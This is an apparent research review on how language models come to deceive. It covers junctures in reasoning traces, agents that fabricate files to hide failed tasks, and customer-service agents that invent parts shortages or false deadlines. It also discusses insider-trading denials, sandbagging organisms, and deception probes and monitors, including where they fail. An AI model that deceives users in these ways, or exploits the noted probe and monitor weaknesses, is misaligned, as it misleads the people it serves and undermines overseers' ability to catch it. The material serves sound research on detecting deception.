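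A Maze Guide trace is more useful. Before the juncture, the model considers several ways to delay the explorer, and then concludes that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable". A juncture raises the deception rate by more than 0.3, so the rate before it was below 0.7, and at least three in ten continuations from that point still ended with an honest recommendation. The model had worked out ways to mislead the explorer without being committed to using any of them, which is closer to the view that the choice comes last. The text alone suggests the opposite order, in which the model first intends to mislead and then looks for a way to do it.

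In an Investment Advisor trace, the model goes back and forth between the client's interest and the commission until it writes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2". In this trace and the maze trace, the sentence that commits the model to deceiving also names the specific deceptive act, so a method that works sentence by sentence can't show whether the commitment or the choice of act came first.

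Merrill and Srivastava don't measure whether the false claim appears before or after the juncture. Offer Negotiation would be the best place to look, because the candidate has to invent a rival salary. The smallest Qwen model has a juncture in 57.9% of its deceptive traces there, so somebody could check about 1,450 traces to see whether the invented salary first appears before or after the juncture.

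### Jumps in some traces and not in others

The four models differ a great deal in how often they show a juncture:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average place in the trace | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Average place in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
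| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The junctures are evidence against a purely gradual account. The smallest Qwen model writes about 43 sentences of reasoning on average. If commitment grew evenly, each sentence would add little more than 0.02 to the rate, and jumps of 0.3 would be very rare. In Maze Guide, 81.8% of this model's deceptive traces contain such a jump.

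In many of the traces without a juncture, the model may have already been leaning strongly towards its eventual choice before the first sentence, rather than committing gradually. Let p₀ be the deception rate before the first sentence. By the time the model has acted, the rate is 1 in a deceptive trace and 0 in an honest one, so the changes add up to 1 − p₀ along a deceptive trace and −p₀ along an honest one. If the model is already 80% likely to deceive when it starts writing, the rate has to rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive trace, and the trace can't contain a juncture unless the rate falls first.

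This probably explains the most lopsided results. In Offer Negotiation, 4.1% of the Llama model's deceptive traces have a juncture, compared with 71.0% of its honest ones, as one would expect if the model leans towards the false claim from the start and has to shift away from it to be honest. The smallest Qwen model shows the opposite pattern in Maze Guide, with junctures in 81.8% of deceptive traces and 1.6% of honest ones.

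The same arithmetic gives better evidence for gradual commitment, though Merrill and Srivastava don't make this argument. Each deceptive trace has an honest partner from the same starting situation. Either p₀ or 1 − p₀ is at least 0.5, so at least one trace in every pair has to move by 0.5 or more. For the larger Qwen model in Bluff, 26.1% of deceptive traces and 10.9% of honest ones have a juncture. Even if these all came from different pairs, at least 63% of pairs have none. In each of those pairs, some trace moved by 0.5 or more without a detected jump above 0.3. The researchers will have missed some jumps, since they tested about 15 points in traces of about 85 sentences, and part of the change may come with the action, after the reasoning ends. But it would take many missed jumps to account for 63% of pairs, so it's unlikely that every deceptive trace has a single deciding sentence.

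A jump may also owe more to chance than to a decision. These models draw each word at random from their predicted probabilities. If a guide gives a shortest path and a detour equal probability, the draw of "LEFT" or "RIGHT" determines the route, and the sentence containing that word becomes a juncture. Shkolnikov shows that draws can matter in this way. His models sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false.

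### What changes inside the model at a juncture

If all commitments worked the same way, a classifier trained to spot them in four settings should also spot them in the fifth. Merrill and Srivastava tested this with several kinds of input. Word counts were close to useless, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. The last layer's activations gave 0.645 to 0.714, and measures of where attention goes gave 0.641 to 0.729. The best combinations of the two gave 0.701 to 0.755, depending on the model.

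The signal carries over between settings only a little, since an AUROC of 0.75 means that the classifier wrongly ranks one in four pairs of positive and negative examples. The most useful measures tracked how far attention had shifted from its earlier pattern toward the current sentence and the ones just before it. Similar measures also predicted honest junctures, so they may detect a model reaching any kind of conclusion, which would make them poor evidence for a step specific to lying.

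The researchers then looked for attention heads that matter at a juncture. They took the deceptive sentence and an honest continuation from the same point, and ranked the heads by how much replacing their deceptive activations with honest ones should lower the probability of the deceptive sentence. They chose the heads in Bluff only, and then tested the same heads in the other settings. The figures below show how far the average probability per token fell there:

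| Model | Heads patched | Honest activations | Same number of random heads | Deceptive activations from unrelated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

Only a few heads matter, even in such different settings, and this is some evidence against the whole-model form. For the two Qwen models, the honest activations also had a much larger effect than deceptive ones from elsewhere. For GPT-OSS-20B the difference is small, and pushing the selected heads in a deceptive direction lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 50.6%, which suggests that almost any disturbance to those heads would lower it.

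All these figures measure the probability of one exact sentence. Activations from any other continuation would make that sentence less likely, even if that continuation deceived in different words. The figures don't include a comparison with a second deceptive continuation from the same point. If its activations lowered the probability just as much, the heads would carry the wording of the next sentence rather than the choice between honesty and deception.

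The effect was smaller when the researchers used steering and measured the outcome itself. At 10 points in each setting, each just before a juncture, they steered the smallest Qwen model's selected heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. Deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. Merrill and Srivastava call this a lower bound, because the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops. But if it can, the outcome can also be settled after the sentence they targeted.

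### Agents that hide a failed task

A build-up might be easier to see over a series of actions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B multi-step tasks that required tools, and built in obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. No prompt asked for deception or rewarded it. In some runs the model reported the failure, and in others it guessed or fabricated a file and presented the task as done.

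In each run, the researchers marked the decisive step, the first one at which the model's behaviour shows how the run will turn out. Their detector averages activations from only the earlier steps and measures whether the result is closer to a pool of honest runs or to a pool of deceptive ones. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, it reached an AUROC of 0.894 with all the steps before the decisive one and 0.904 without the last seven of those steps.

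Li and colleagues also applied eight detectors of this kind from the beginning of each run. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is close to chance, and 0.800 after ten steps. The researchers conclude that deception is an evolving process inside the agent.

Sudden decisions could produce the same curve. Suppose the activations change abruptly at step 6. The detector uses the average over all steps so far, so the new state makes up a sixth of that average after six steps and half after ten. If different runs change at different steps, averaging over runs smooths the curve further. The set of runs also changes, because only runs with at least ten steps before the decisive one count towards the ten-step figure. For the same reason, the 0.904 comes only from longer runs, so it doesn't show that the signal in a typical run is as strong seven steps earlier.

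A deeper difficulty is that Li and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, so it always takes the most probable next token. If the tools also behave the same way every time, each task has only one possible outcome, and continuing a run many times from any point would always give the same ending. The rising curve would then show how well a detector can predict an outcome that was fixed from the start. Honest and deceptive runs would also have to come from different tasks, so the detector may partly be recognising the kinds of task in which this model tends to fabricate. The result after one step is some evidence against this, since the model has the task description from the beginning.

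When the detector flagged a run, the researchers steered the activations in every layer towards the honest average. Of 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 (56.0%) became honest and 7 became unusable. But of 48 flagged runs that would have been honest anyway, 13 became deceptive. Steering towards honesty shouldn't do that, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. A comparison with steering in a random direction would help to separate the two effects. The steering also continued through the rest of the run, so we can't tell which step it affected.

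### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

Written reasoning can also be misleading about when a model settles on an answer. One experiment tested this with Gemma-2-9B on four kinds of yes-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Linear probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict its final answer. On three of the four tasks, their AUROC passed 0.9 at some layer.

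Steering the activations along the probes' directions often made the model change its answer. Of 69 responses to the sports questions under the strongest steering, 34 gave true facts that didn't support the answer. Another 31 supported it with invented facts, for example that scoring a bicycle kick is a common goal in basketball. In those 31, the model seems to have reached its answer first and then invented facts to fit it. These may not be lies, because steering could also have changed what the model represented as true, but the order matches the intention-first view.

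If a model treats a lie in the same way, a sentence like "the advisor should recommend Option 2" may express a decision that was fixed before the first written word. Anyone who dates the decision by reading the trace would then date it too late. Merrill and Srivastava's method is less prone to this error, because if the answer were already fixed, nearly all continuations would end in deception from the first sentence on, and the trace would have no juncture.

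But their corpus leaves out most such cases, because it includes only starting situations that produced both an honest and a deceptive response. The finding that junctures come on average 57% to 67% of the way through applies to traces whose outcome was not settled at the start. It doesn't measure how often the outcome is already settled before these models start to write.

A measured juncture can also come after part of the decision has been made. A seller model might decide early to conceal the fault if the buyer seems unlikely to have the car inspected. The rate would jump only many sentences later, when the model concludes that this buyer won't. An early leaning that raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.45 would also fall below the threshold, so the juncture would be placed at a later sentence that raises it to 0.9.

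When the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins, the model may still have decided at a single moment, somewhere in its layers, while reading the prompt. Sampling continuations can't find that moment because it can only split the process between pieces of text.

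## What strategic deception needs beyond negation

Many of the lies in these experiments could take only one form. Suppose instead that a man is selling a car whose gearbox slips out of second gear. In March a garage advised him to replace the gearbox, and now a buyer asks what condition it is in. Merrill and Srivastava's car-sales setting recorded only whether the model concealed the fault, which leaves out most of what this seller would have to do to deceive the buyer.

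A true-false liar needs only two inputs, the truth t and the decision d, because the answer is t XOR d. The seller has to work out several things that those two inputs don't determine.

### The seller's problem

To begin with, he has to judge whether lying pays, whereas XOR takes d as given. Say the buyer would pay £4,000 for the car if he knew about the gearbox and £5,000 if he didn't. If he finds out about the lie, he walks away, and the seller has to take £3,500 from a dealer. With q as the chance that the buyer finds out, lying pays when

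5,000(1 − q) + 3,500q > 4,000

which means when q is below two thirds. But q depends on the lie. A claim that the gearbox is brand new invites a request for the receipt, while "it's never given me any trouble" is hard to check. If q is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, only the second is worth telling. A seller who weighs this up properly must therefore have at least one possible lie in mind before he decides. A less careful one might go by a rule of thumb, such as that private buyers rarely pay for an inspection, and decide before he has thought of anything to say.

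He also needs a falsehood that this buyer will believe. The opposite of "it slips out of second gear" is "it doesn't slip out of second gear", which is an oddly specific answer to a general question. He could say that the gearbox is fine, or that a specialist rebuilt it last year, but he can't choose between those lies just by negating the truth.

What the seller should say also depends on what the buyer already knows. If he felt the gear slip on a test drive, a flat denial won't work, and the seller might blame cold oil. If he hasn't driven the car, "it's fine" may be enough. The truth and the decision to lie are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only t and d gives both buyers the same answer.

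A seller's lies also have to stay consistent across later questions. Suppose the last gearbox service was in 2023, and the buyer asks in turn whether it was in 2023, 2024 or 2025. A seller who reverses each answer says no to 2023, yes to 2024 and yes to 2025. Each answer works as a lie on its own, but together they reveal that he is lying, because the last service can't have been in two different years. He has to pick one false history, remember it, and derive his later answers from it.

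He may also do better without saying anything false. He could talk about the new tyres, or truthfully say that a garage looked at the gearbox in March. A NOT gate always outputs the false answer, so it can't produce either reply.

### Deceit learned from people

Dearnaley made a similar point in the post that prompted the question of order. A deceiver has to keep coming up with plausible lies, preferably by modelling how the other person thinks, and has to keep those lies consistent with each other and separate from what he really believes. A language model can learn all of this from its training text, which contains millions of examples of people deceiving one another. Dearnaley concluded that if training accidentally produces a deceitful assistant, it has much more likely reused this learned deceit than built the same abilities from scratch.

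His argument depends on a difference between two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text and receives a detailed correction on every token. Secretly pursuing another aim would require extra machinery that doesn't improve its predictions, so training would tend to remove it. Imitating deceitful people does improve its predictions, because such people appear in the text.

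In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human ratings, feedback is sparser and sometimes wrong. Dearnaley imagines hurried, badly paid raters who slightly favour flattery. If the model already associates flattery with deceit, rewarding flattery may also strengthen deceit, and the model may learn to seem honest rather than be honest. If the model already has the parts of this strategy, training may find it more easily than its complexity would suggest.

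This is an argument about what is simpler to learn, and Dearnaley offered no measurements for it. It also gives no reason to expect either step to come first. Human writing mostly contains the finished lies, and a network could learn to produce them by a process quite unlike the one a human liar uses.

### How models behave when they lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that models do more than negate. The experiments mainly used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Its lies were almost always plausible. For instance, when asked who developed Windows 95, lying models named a company. GPT-3.5 also stood by its lies more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?", though the researchers hadn't told it to.

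In one scenario with no instruction to lie, GPT-3.5 played a pet-shop salesperson who had a sales quota and was selling a dog breed prone to illness. When a buyer asked about health problems, it conceded that all breeds can have them, then praised this one's longevity and robust health. The concession is true, and it makes the praise easier to believe.

Standing by a lie may be a separate skill from telling one. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3, an older model, on single false answers. It reaffirmed its lies only 47% of the time, about what random yes and no answers would give. Another version, trained on dialogues with a follow-up question and a false confirmation, reaffirmed its lies every time. If training switched on a complete set of human habits of deceit, the first version should have defended its lies too. Models may therefore reuse these habits one at a time.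 GPT-3.5 also sometimes abandoned a lie after three or four unrelated questions and answered the original question truthfully, though it never admitted to having lied.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 newer models as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not give customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, a neutral question checks that the model knows what the company owes. The prompt then either gives the agent a business incentive to withhold it or explicitly tells the agent to deny the claim and invent an explanation.

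With customers who started out distrustful, the instruction raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of lying from 9% to 88%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases with the incentive alone and in 86% with the instruction, while GPT-5.5 never lied. A model's willingness to lie on request therefore poorly predicts whether it will lie for advantage.

Some of these lies take the same kind of work as the car seller's. In a vehicle-recall case, Gemini-2.5-Flash invented a shortage of parts to hide a free repair and steered the customer towards a paid one. In an insurance case, a customer doubted an earlier agent's claim that nobody could appeal against a refusal. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed that the plan had an appeals process, then falsely said that the deadline for this refusal had passed. It replaced the claim the customer doubted with one that was harder to check. In both cases the prompt had told the model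 to lie.

Spontaneous lies used slightly fewer methods than instructed ones. A separate model labelled 4,000 lies with up to five methods each, such as inventing a company policy or pressuring the customer, and found an average of 2.6 in spontaneous lies and 3.0 in instructed ones. But the prompt that told the model to lie also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, which may have suggested the extra methods.

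The models seemed less skilled at judging when a lie would work. Among the 11 that lied most readily, the share of spontaneous lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Yet these models lied in about 38% of cases whatever the customer's initial trust. Someone who lied only when it was likely to work would have lied less to the distrustful customers. But the models couldn't see the trust level and had to guess it from what the customer wrote, so they may have lacked information rather than skill.

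### A simple choice behind an elaborate lie

It would be a mistake to infer from all this that the decision to deceive must be complex as well. Let V(s) be the chance that the buyer leaves believing the gearbox is faulty if the seller says s. An honest seller who wants to inform him picks the s with the highest V. A deceptive one picks the lowest, among the things he thinks he can get away with. Both choose s to maximise

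(1 − 2d) · V(s)

because the factor in front is 1 for the honest seller (d = 0) and −1 for the deceptive one (d = 1). Everything the seller knows about cars and about this buyer goes into V, and the decision only changes a sign. The NOT-gate model could therefore be wrong about the content of a complex lie and still right about the choice behind it.

This is an idealised picture, and nobody has found such a formula inside a language model. But steering experiments suggest that a simple change can make a model fabricate a lot. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. Another model scored the answers for fabrication from 0 to 100. The average score was 6.2 without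 steering and 84.8 when Luikham steered the model along a direction for fabrication. Steering along six random directions gave averages between 3.9 and 7.3.

The steering was the same in every scenario, so the model must have supplied the details of each false answer itself. But the direction came from prompts that told the model to deceive "using fabrication", so adding it may work much like giving that instruction. Many of the false answers may also have been short, since the example question (whether a guard failure had caused an injury) needs only a "no".

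The model may also not normally rely on such a simple switch. The direction that worked best came from the last token of the prompt. But when Luikham trained probes at that token to predict which spontaneous replies would be deceptive, they did little better than guessing, at 53%. Probes on the tokens of the reply reached 93%. Either the model usually decided whether to deceive while it was writing the reply, or it had already decided but represented the decision in a form that the probes couldn't read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also finds that information about deception is spread over many directions, each too weak to use alone.

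The older GPT-3.5 results also show signs of a general switch. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 16 prompts that told the model to lie once and then answer truthfully, and only two worked. When they told it to lie about a single topic, it gave wrong answers to 72% of questions on that topic and 27% of the others, compared with 9% when told to be honest. But in role-plays where the model lied to reach a goal, such as selling a dog, its answers to unrelated factual questions didn't change. Whatever governs those lies has to specify what to lie about as well as whether to lie.

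The car seller's calculation raises a more basic objection to the simple switch. If he lies only when his best lie is worth more than the truth, he has to work out some of the lie before deciding to tell it. Then d is the result of comparing the lies he has found with the truth, not an input to the search for a lie. The customer-service results count slightly against this, since models that compared lies in this way should have been more sensitive to distrust. Those results better fit a rougher rule, in which the incentive triggers the lie and the model works out the details afterwards.

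### Whether kinds of deception differ inside the model

If one switch governs all deception, different kinds of deception should look alike inside the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined 16 kinds in Gemma-2-9B. For each kind, they wrote an honest and a dishonest system prompt and trained a probe to detect which one the model had received. They ran all the probes on the same replies and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together.

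Fifteen of the sixteen probes fell into three groups, and the probe for counterfeiting stood apart. One group contained the probes for overt lies, concealment and partial truths, and another contained those for white lies, evasion and forgery, so both mixed false statements with other ways of misleading. This suggests that the model represents a misleading truth more like an outright lie than its literal content would imply. But the average correlation in the group with overt lies was only 0.53. At that level, one probe's scores account for about 28% of the variation in another's (0.53² ≈ 0.28), so the probes are far from detecting one common signal.

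Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the deception. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, and the choice of factual statements used to train them explained 2.5%.

The training method makes that conclusion hard to avoid, whatever the model does. The researchers supplied the replies and used the same factual statement after the honest prompt and the dishonest one. They also cut off the last five tokens so that the probes couldn't use the statement's truth or falsity. Because the model never composed a lie, the probes had no invented content to learn from. They may have picked up an intention or a trace of the words in the prompt. The grouping also comes from a single layer of one model.

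### Misleading truths

When the seller says that a garage looked at the gearbox in March, his statement is true. He believes it, so it isn't a lie in the sense used here. He doesn't decide to say something false, but he does decide to leave the buyer with a false belief.

The formula with V still covers this case. The seller searches only among true statements and picks the one that makes the buyer least likely to suspect a fault. The choice to deceive can be as simple as before, but it now reverses the buyer's conclusion. A model could deceive in this way without computing NOT t for the sentence it writes, and a detector that compares each statement with the model's beliefs would find no conflict.

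The sentence alone doesn't show that the seller is being deceptive either, because he could say the same thing honestly to a buyer who has already read the garage's report. The two cases differ in what the buyer will infer, so a researcher would have to find where the model represents the listener's beliefs as well as its own.

Evidence on such cases is scarce. The customer-service study's scoring instructions don't count true statements or omissions as false claims, so an agent that misled its customer using only true statements would count as honest. Luikham planned to include technically true but misleading answers but dropped them because Llama rarely gave any spontaneously.

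Omission was much easier to produce. Before any steering, omission scores averaged 49.7 in Luikham's scenarios, compared with 6.2 for fabrication. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of scenarios, and the scoring model sometimes marked an answer down for leaving out details the user didn't need. But it suggests that when this model has a reason to mislead and no instructions about how, it is more likely to leave out the truth than to contradict it.

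## Whether findings on simple lies carry over to complex deception

Researchers have few examples of lies as carefully planned as the car seller's, so they usually train a detector on simple lies and test it on more complicated ones. If the detector still works, the two kinds of lie may share an internal signal. Findings about lies like "False" and "Sydney" might then also apply to a model that conceals a crime from its manager.

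Sceptics suspect that such detectors learn something that merely accompanies the lies in the training data. A detector might respond to the instruction to lie, to the format of the conversation, or to any false sentence, whoever wrote it. It would then catch new lies that share that feature and miss the rest.

Even if a detector does pick up something about lying, that something could be the decision to lie, the false content, or a trace the lie leaves behind. So for each test we need to ask whether anything transferred to complex deception and, if so, what it could have been.

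### From instructed lies to insider trading

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a shared signal. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple factual statements, each following a system prompt that called for either honesty or deception. They tested the probes on longer scenarios, including role-plays, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

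In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot and gets a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit or deny this. The model has no instruction to deny it, so a denial is much closer to a spontaneous lie than anything in the training data.

The probes also caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to give false alarms on only 1% of honest ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method scores each reply by its average over tokens, while the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they set it from the averages instead, the catch rate on the role-plays fell from 96% to 73.2%, so a monitor would miss more than a quarter of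 those lies. The AUROC results are unaffected because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The transfer is still impressive given how simple the training data were, but it doesn't separate the decision to lie from the content of the lie. In training, the researchers supplied the statements, so the model invented nothing. In the tests, the model wrote the replies itself, and the probe's score is an average over a whole reply. A high score could reflect an intention to deceive, or it could reflect the model representing the words it has just written as false.

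### Agents with a hidden task

The most extensive evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. This is close to the definition of a lie used here, and they don't try to detect intent or misleading truths. To avoid working out what each model believes, they used falsehoods that contradict either an earlier part of the transcript or a well-known fact.

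About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets. The researchers added a follow-up question to these, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that may be true or false, so many of the lies in the training data are yes-no lies.

The tests used 14 far more complicated scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent works through a long job with software tools. In some runs, the agent's prompt gives it a hidden side task that the user didn't ask for. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for a prewritten "No" with its score for a prewritten "Yes".

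The best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitoring model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In a second set of scenarios, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, one of the probes on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The researchers say state-of-the-art monitoring still relies on models that read text, so results like these could matter in practice.

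But the researchers, not the agent, wrote the "No", and the probe detects whether the agent's activations mark it as false. The result is good evidence that something learned from simple falsehoods also works on long, realistic tasks. It isn't evidence about deciding to lie or constructing a lie, because the agent neither chose the "No" nor invented anything. The prompt even supplied the aim of pursuing a side task.

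In a test on political censorship, the lies were closer to the kind that a model has to construct. The researchers asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions and let them write their own answers. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every probe on all but the smallest model. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judging model rated as almost certainly truthful or almost certainly deceptive, which made the test easier. A probe that reads the whole answer could also use differences in tone and vocabulary between propaganda and a frank account.

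### Models that training has taught to lie

Transfer has been harder with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) included some in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of prompted and trained lies. One of these organisms secretly assumes that the user is a man and denies it when asked. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did little better than chance in many of the *Liars' Bench* settings. So did the detector built by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which relies on putting a series of unrelated yes-no questions to a suspected liar.

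Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some underperform on maths questions in English, some fabricate academic citations, and some secretly assume the user's gender. All of them deny this behaviour when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, with the AUROC in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

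| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Activations across the reply | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the yes or no to that question | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

A judging model that could read the organisms' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

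The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it in, the first and third detectors still did no better than chance. These two evidently can't detect this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained in. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its failure on the trained model seems to come from the training itself.

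Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism and one new kind. They compared an organism's denials of its own hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets. The larger training set and more flexible probes may explain some of the improvement. But a method that needs no trained probe, and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the most flexible probe. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the model a well-chosen question.

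The exceptions also show how much the probe's results depend on what the model believes at the time. The probe's AUROC on the maths organism's denials was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the organism underperforming. The researchers think that without the example, the organism may not believe it has the goal of underperforming. The new organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged 2% of the same denials to free users. If the model believes it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users, those denials aren't lies, and not flagging them was correct.

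### Learning the instruction

The clearest evidence that a probe can learn to detect an instruction to lie, rather than the lie itself, comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data contrasted honest answers with answers given after an instruction to lie. The models answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases where they were instructed to lie, and the probes didn't distinguish these correct answers from actual lies. In the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for actual lies and 0.998 for the correct answers given after the instruction.

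As with the failed lies that Yang and colleagues studied, anything that failed and successful lies have in common can't be the decision to lie, and it can't be false content, since the failed lies had none. The paper allows that the probe could have been detecting an unfulfilled intention, but a simpler explanation is that it was detecting the instruction itself.

The same work tested whether probes transfer between kinds of deception. These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model:

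| Training data | Instructed wrong answers | Role-play | Answers contradicting the model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers contradicting the model's belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Moving each probe to the layer that worked best for the new kind of lie didn't help on average. But an AUROC of 0.147 is far enough below the chance level of 0.5 to show a reversed ranking, so something connects those two kinds of lie. Probes carried over better between kinds of lie in the smaller models. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the role-play probe scored 0.874 on instructed wrong answers and 0.854 on answers that contradict the model's belief.

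Training a probe on more varied prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues retrained their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe with prompt pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, who had written some to target particular kinds of deception and others only to vary the wording. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with accuracy rising for some models and falling for others.

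### Learning the format

A detector can also pass a transfer test because the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct between lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. The paper says that the probe may have learned the template of the answers, and it leaves a test on a different format for future work. The transfer between subjects therefore doesn't tell us whether anything specific to lying transferred.

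In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) changed the format by building short chats around 5,202 true and false statements. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on the plain statements worked well on chats that ended with the true or false claim. They did poorly when small talk followed the claim, and training them on short chats didn't fix this.

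Adding a closing line that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation greatly improved the results. An irrelevant closing line about counting letters also helped somewhat. The probes read only the last token, and without an added line, information about the lie had probably either not reached that token or reached it in a different form. The follow-up questions in the *Telling FIBS* tests may work partly for the same reason. These experiments test only whether a sentence is represented as false, because the researchers wrote the assistant's replies and neither model decided to lie or invented a lie.

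Style can have a similar effect. In the Gemma 3 tests, asking for answers in the style of a pirate or Shakespeare reduced the performance of the largest model's probes to chance. Training the probes on plain answers and four styles brought their average AUROC on four other styles back up to 0.983. The signal was therefore still present, and the probes had failed because their training data was too narrow.

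### Learning one kind of falsehood

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has one general signal for truth or many specific ones. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used true and false claims of five kinds, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on some of the scenarios that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used.

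The probes failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model abandons its own earlier answer for one that a self-described expert prefers. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they break the user's expectation. A true statement that the model believes isn't a lie under the definition used here, but the result still helps show what the probes detect. A probe that detected falsity would have ranked these statements backwards and scored near 0, and one that detected broken expectations would have scored near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

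Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of claim together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. When they removed the general directions and trained again on what was left, they also found directions that work for only one kind of claim.

They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). If w₁ is the probe's weight vector and w₂ that of a probe trained on the new data, the measure is

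w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the new activations. A probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance between the two probes' scores. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between those scores on the new data. A probe whose scores agree with those of a working probe will naturally work too, so the measure describes successful transfer more than it explains it.

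Training a model to be an assistant may create some of the gaps. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other claims scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it. Results on one version of a model may therefore not hold for another version.

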